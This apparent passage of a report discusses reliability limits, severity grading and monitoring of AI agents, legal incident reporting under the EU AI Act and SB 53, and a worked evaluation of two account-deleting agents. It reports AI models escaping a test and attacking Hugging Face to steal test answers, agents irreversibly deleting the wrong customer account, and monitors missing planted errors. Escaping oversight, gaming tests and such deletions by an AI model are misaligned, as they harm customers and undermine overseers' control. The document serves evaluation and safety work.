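The *damage-free run rate* is the share of runs in the middle column. Ordinary benchmarks miss dangerous successes because they give the agent full marks for finishing the task.

The researchers tested whether the way an agent issues commands affects its results. In one version, the agent could type any command into the network's devices. In another, it filled in a structured request, and separate software made the change, checked it and reversed it if something went wrong. The main task was to add two sites, move two and remove one for a customer with 25 sites. When the agent could type any command, it completed none of its six attempts and used all 40 permitted steps each time. With structured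 requests, it completed all six in about three steps each. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would happen by chance only one time in 32.

None of the 88 runs, across both methods and the other tests, damaged an existing service. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such damage would be about 3.4%, more than 3,000 times the target. The researchers mostly credit the network, which kept customers separate so that a mistake with one couldn't reach another. The result is therefore good evidence for separating customers but weak evidence about how careful the agents were. The researchers plan to test services that share settings, where a careless change could do more damage.

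### Tying each level to a response

A release limit doesn't specify how staff should respond to a failure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the four military severity categories and assigns a response to each.

| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
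| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses something significant | A person reviews the work before anyone relies on it |
| L3, marginal | Produces poorer but usable results | Check a sample periodically |
| L4, negligible | Has almost no effect | Handle automatically or leave for later |

Boston and colleagues tested the scheme on an early version of an AI system for auditing company accounts. The system processed 120 made-up sets of financial documents, 100 of them with one planted error, and clean versions of those 100 sets. Over 220 runs, the monitoring software produced 10,453 findings. It graded 10,210 as L3 and 243 as L2, and sent only the L2 findings to people. They describe this as a 43-fold reduction in work for reviewers.

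The reduction is real, but it doesn't show that people received the right findings. A fault in the test set-up caused 220 of the 243 findings. Hidden files made the software expect 20 documents when there were only 10. Most of the L3 findings looked marginal individually but came from a single serious bug that made the system read every document as an invoice.

The system also reported nothing wrong in any of the 100 runs with a planted error, and the monitors couldn't distinguish those runs from clean ones. Under the scheme, missing a significant error is an L2 failure. Boston and colleagues report that the planted errors were undetectable, and sensibly argue that developers should fix such bugs before measuring subtler mistakes. Their finding also means that a low count at the upper levels is worth little until the tester has planted severe failures and confirmed that the monitors catch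 them.

Responses to individual errors are a useful addition to release limits. One destroyed account in the first week is weak evidence about an agent's true failure rate, but it is a good reason to suspend the agent's delete permission while someone investigates.

### What companies must report by law

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets a maximum failure rate for releasing an agent. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard for releasing frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models). Both laws require companies to report some incidents, but with very different thresholds.

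The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a frontier model, or by someone stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, according to the California State Assembly. It is also a critical incident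 when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Lowest threshold | Serious harm to one person, or to property or the environment | Injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; over $1 billion for property damage |
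| Near misses | Not included | Only some cases of deception by the model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days for high-risk systems, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have counted incidents that "might have led" to serious harm as serious incidents. The final Act dropped these words, so a blocked command isn't a serious incident, however much damage it could have done.

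SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The AI Act is only partly in effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most other rules took effect, and enforcement began, in August 2026. But a 2026 amendment delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems will therefore probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

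California's threshold has already excluded a major incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about it from OpenAI and outside investigators. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

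In November 2026, an official report recommended that California expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that existing state laws require very little information even when they apply.

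A company that tests a customer-service agent can't use either law as its severity scale. Agent B would have to destroy 10,000 accounts in one incident to reach California's threshold for property damage, and the PocketOS deletion was far below it. The company has to set its own limits, which should be much stricter than the legal ones.

### Objections to strict limits

An agent that refuses every task would meet all three limits, so strict limits could reward agents for doing nothing. In the *ANI-Gamut* tests, the agent that never finished the main task had the same perfect damage-free rate as the one that always finished it.

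To fix this, the company should set a minimum success rate alongside the limits. It could require at least 90% of runs to end in clean success, a threshold that both A (95%) and B (98%) meet. Graders should also count a wrongful refusal as an error and grade its consequences, as they would for the missed warranty claim.

"Zero tolerance" also needs a precise meaning, because no test can prove that a failure rate is zero. It makes more sense as a rule that every severe failure leads to an investigation and a pause.

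Limits also give developers a stronger reason to get borderline cases downgraded from severe, since one more severe failure could block a release. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems.

Baali and Raj remove much of this temptation by fixing the severity of each type of failure in advance. For example, any account change before verification is critical, even if the caller was genuine. Some harmless mistakes therefore get a high grade, but the developer can't negotiate over each one. Where a grade does need judgement, the graders shouldn't work for the developer or know how close the agent is to its limit. If the decision is the same whether all the disputed cases get their lower grades or their higher ones, arguing over the grades is pointless.

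The hardest objection to answer is that limits only hide the value judgements that weights make explicit. Somebody still has to decide that 0.1 severe failures per 10,000 tasks is acceptable and 0.2 is not, and which failures count as severe. In Baali and Raj's test of voice agents, changing the pass mark changed which agent looked best, although they write that the order of the agents is stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tied for tenth when a reply delayed by more than three seconds failed a call, but second when only failures that created a material risk counted.

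With limits, the company still has to make these judgements, but it can make them before it sees the results, in terms that a customer can understand and dispute. It can also set a limit on destroyed accounts without deciding how much an account is worth. Expected loss is still useful for choosing among agents that meet every limit, where a mistake in the weights can do less damage.

A fixed limit can still lead to a bad decision, such as rejecting an agent that slightly exceeds the limit on severe failures but prevents thousands of moderate ones. A company may reasonably raise the limit in such a case, but it should do so openly, give its reasons and apply the new limit to every agent.

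### A one-page report

The report below contains the information readers need to apply their own limits to agents A and B. Brackets show two-sided 95% intervals per 10,000 runs, so the intervals' upper ends are slightly higher than the one-sided bounds above. Any details not mentioned earlier are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 different tasks, one run each | Same tasks |
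| Opportunities for severe failure | All 10,000, because the agent could always delete accounts; 100 tasks asked for a deletion | Same |
| Runs without failure | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Minor failures | 450 (410–492) | 160 (136–187) |
| Moderate failures | 50 (37–66) | 36 (25–50) |
| Severe failures | 0 (0–3.7) | 4 (1.1–10.2) |
| Reversibility | Staff could reverse or compensate for all 500 failures | Staff could reverse or compensate for 196; four were irreversible |
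| Near misses, also counted as minor failures | 3 attempts to delete the wrong account, stopped only because the customer had an unpaid invoice | 5 attempts, stopped in the same way |
| Rater agreement on "severe" | Kappa undefined, because neither rater used the grade | Kappa 0.49; raters agreed on two runs and disagreed on four |
| Worst case | Tried to delete a customer's account while merging duplicates. It would have succeeded if the customer had paid an invoice. | Was asked to delete a duplicate and deleted another customer with the same name. No copy of the records survives. |
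| Not tested | Sending email; later versions of the model | Same |

The company shouldn't release either agent with permission to delete accounts on its own. B fails the limit for severe errors even if the company counts only the two runs that both raters called severe, because the lower end of the interval would still be 0.24 per 10,000, more than twice the limit.

A had no severe failures, which is not enough to establish whether it meets the limit, but its near misses show that it does not. If the three blocked deletions count as severe, the lower end of A's interval is 0.6 per 10,000. The invoice rule would still stop some deletions in real use, but even if it stopped half of them, the lower end would be 0.3 per 10,000, three times the limit. Running another 300,000 tasks in the hope of a clean record would probably waste money.

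The company could let an agent delete accounts if an employee had to approve each deletion. B tried to delete the wrong account nine times, counting the five blocked attempts, so its upper bound is 15.7 attempts per 10,000 tasks. To bring destroyed accounts below the limit, the employee could miss no more than one bad request in 157. The company could test this by planting 470 bad requests in the employee's normal work. If the employee caught all of them, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate was no higher than one in 157. The planted requests need to be spread over weeks among good ones, because people become less careful when nearly everything they check is fine.

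Taking away the delete permission is simpler. Employees would handle the 1% of tasks that ask for a deletion, and neither agent could destroy an account. B would then be the better choice, at $0.80 per task compared with A's $1.23. Before releasing B, the company should repeat the test without the permission and check what B does when the system refuses a deletion.
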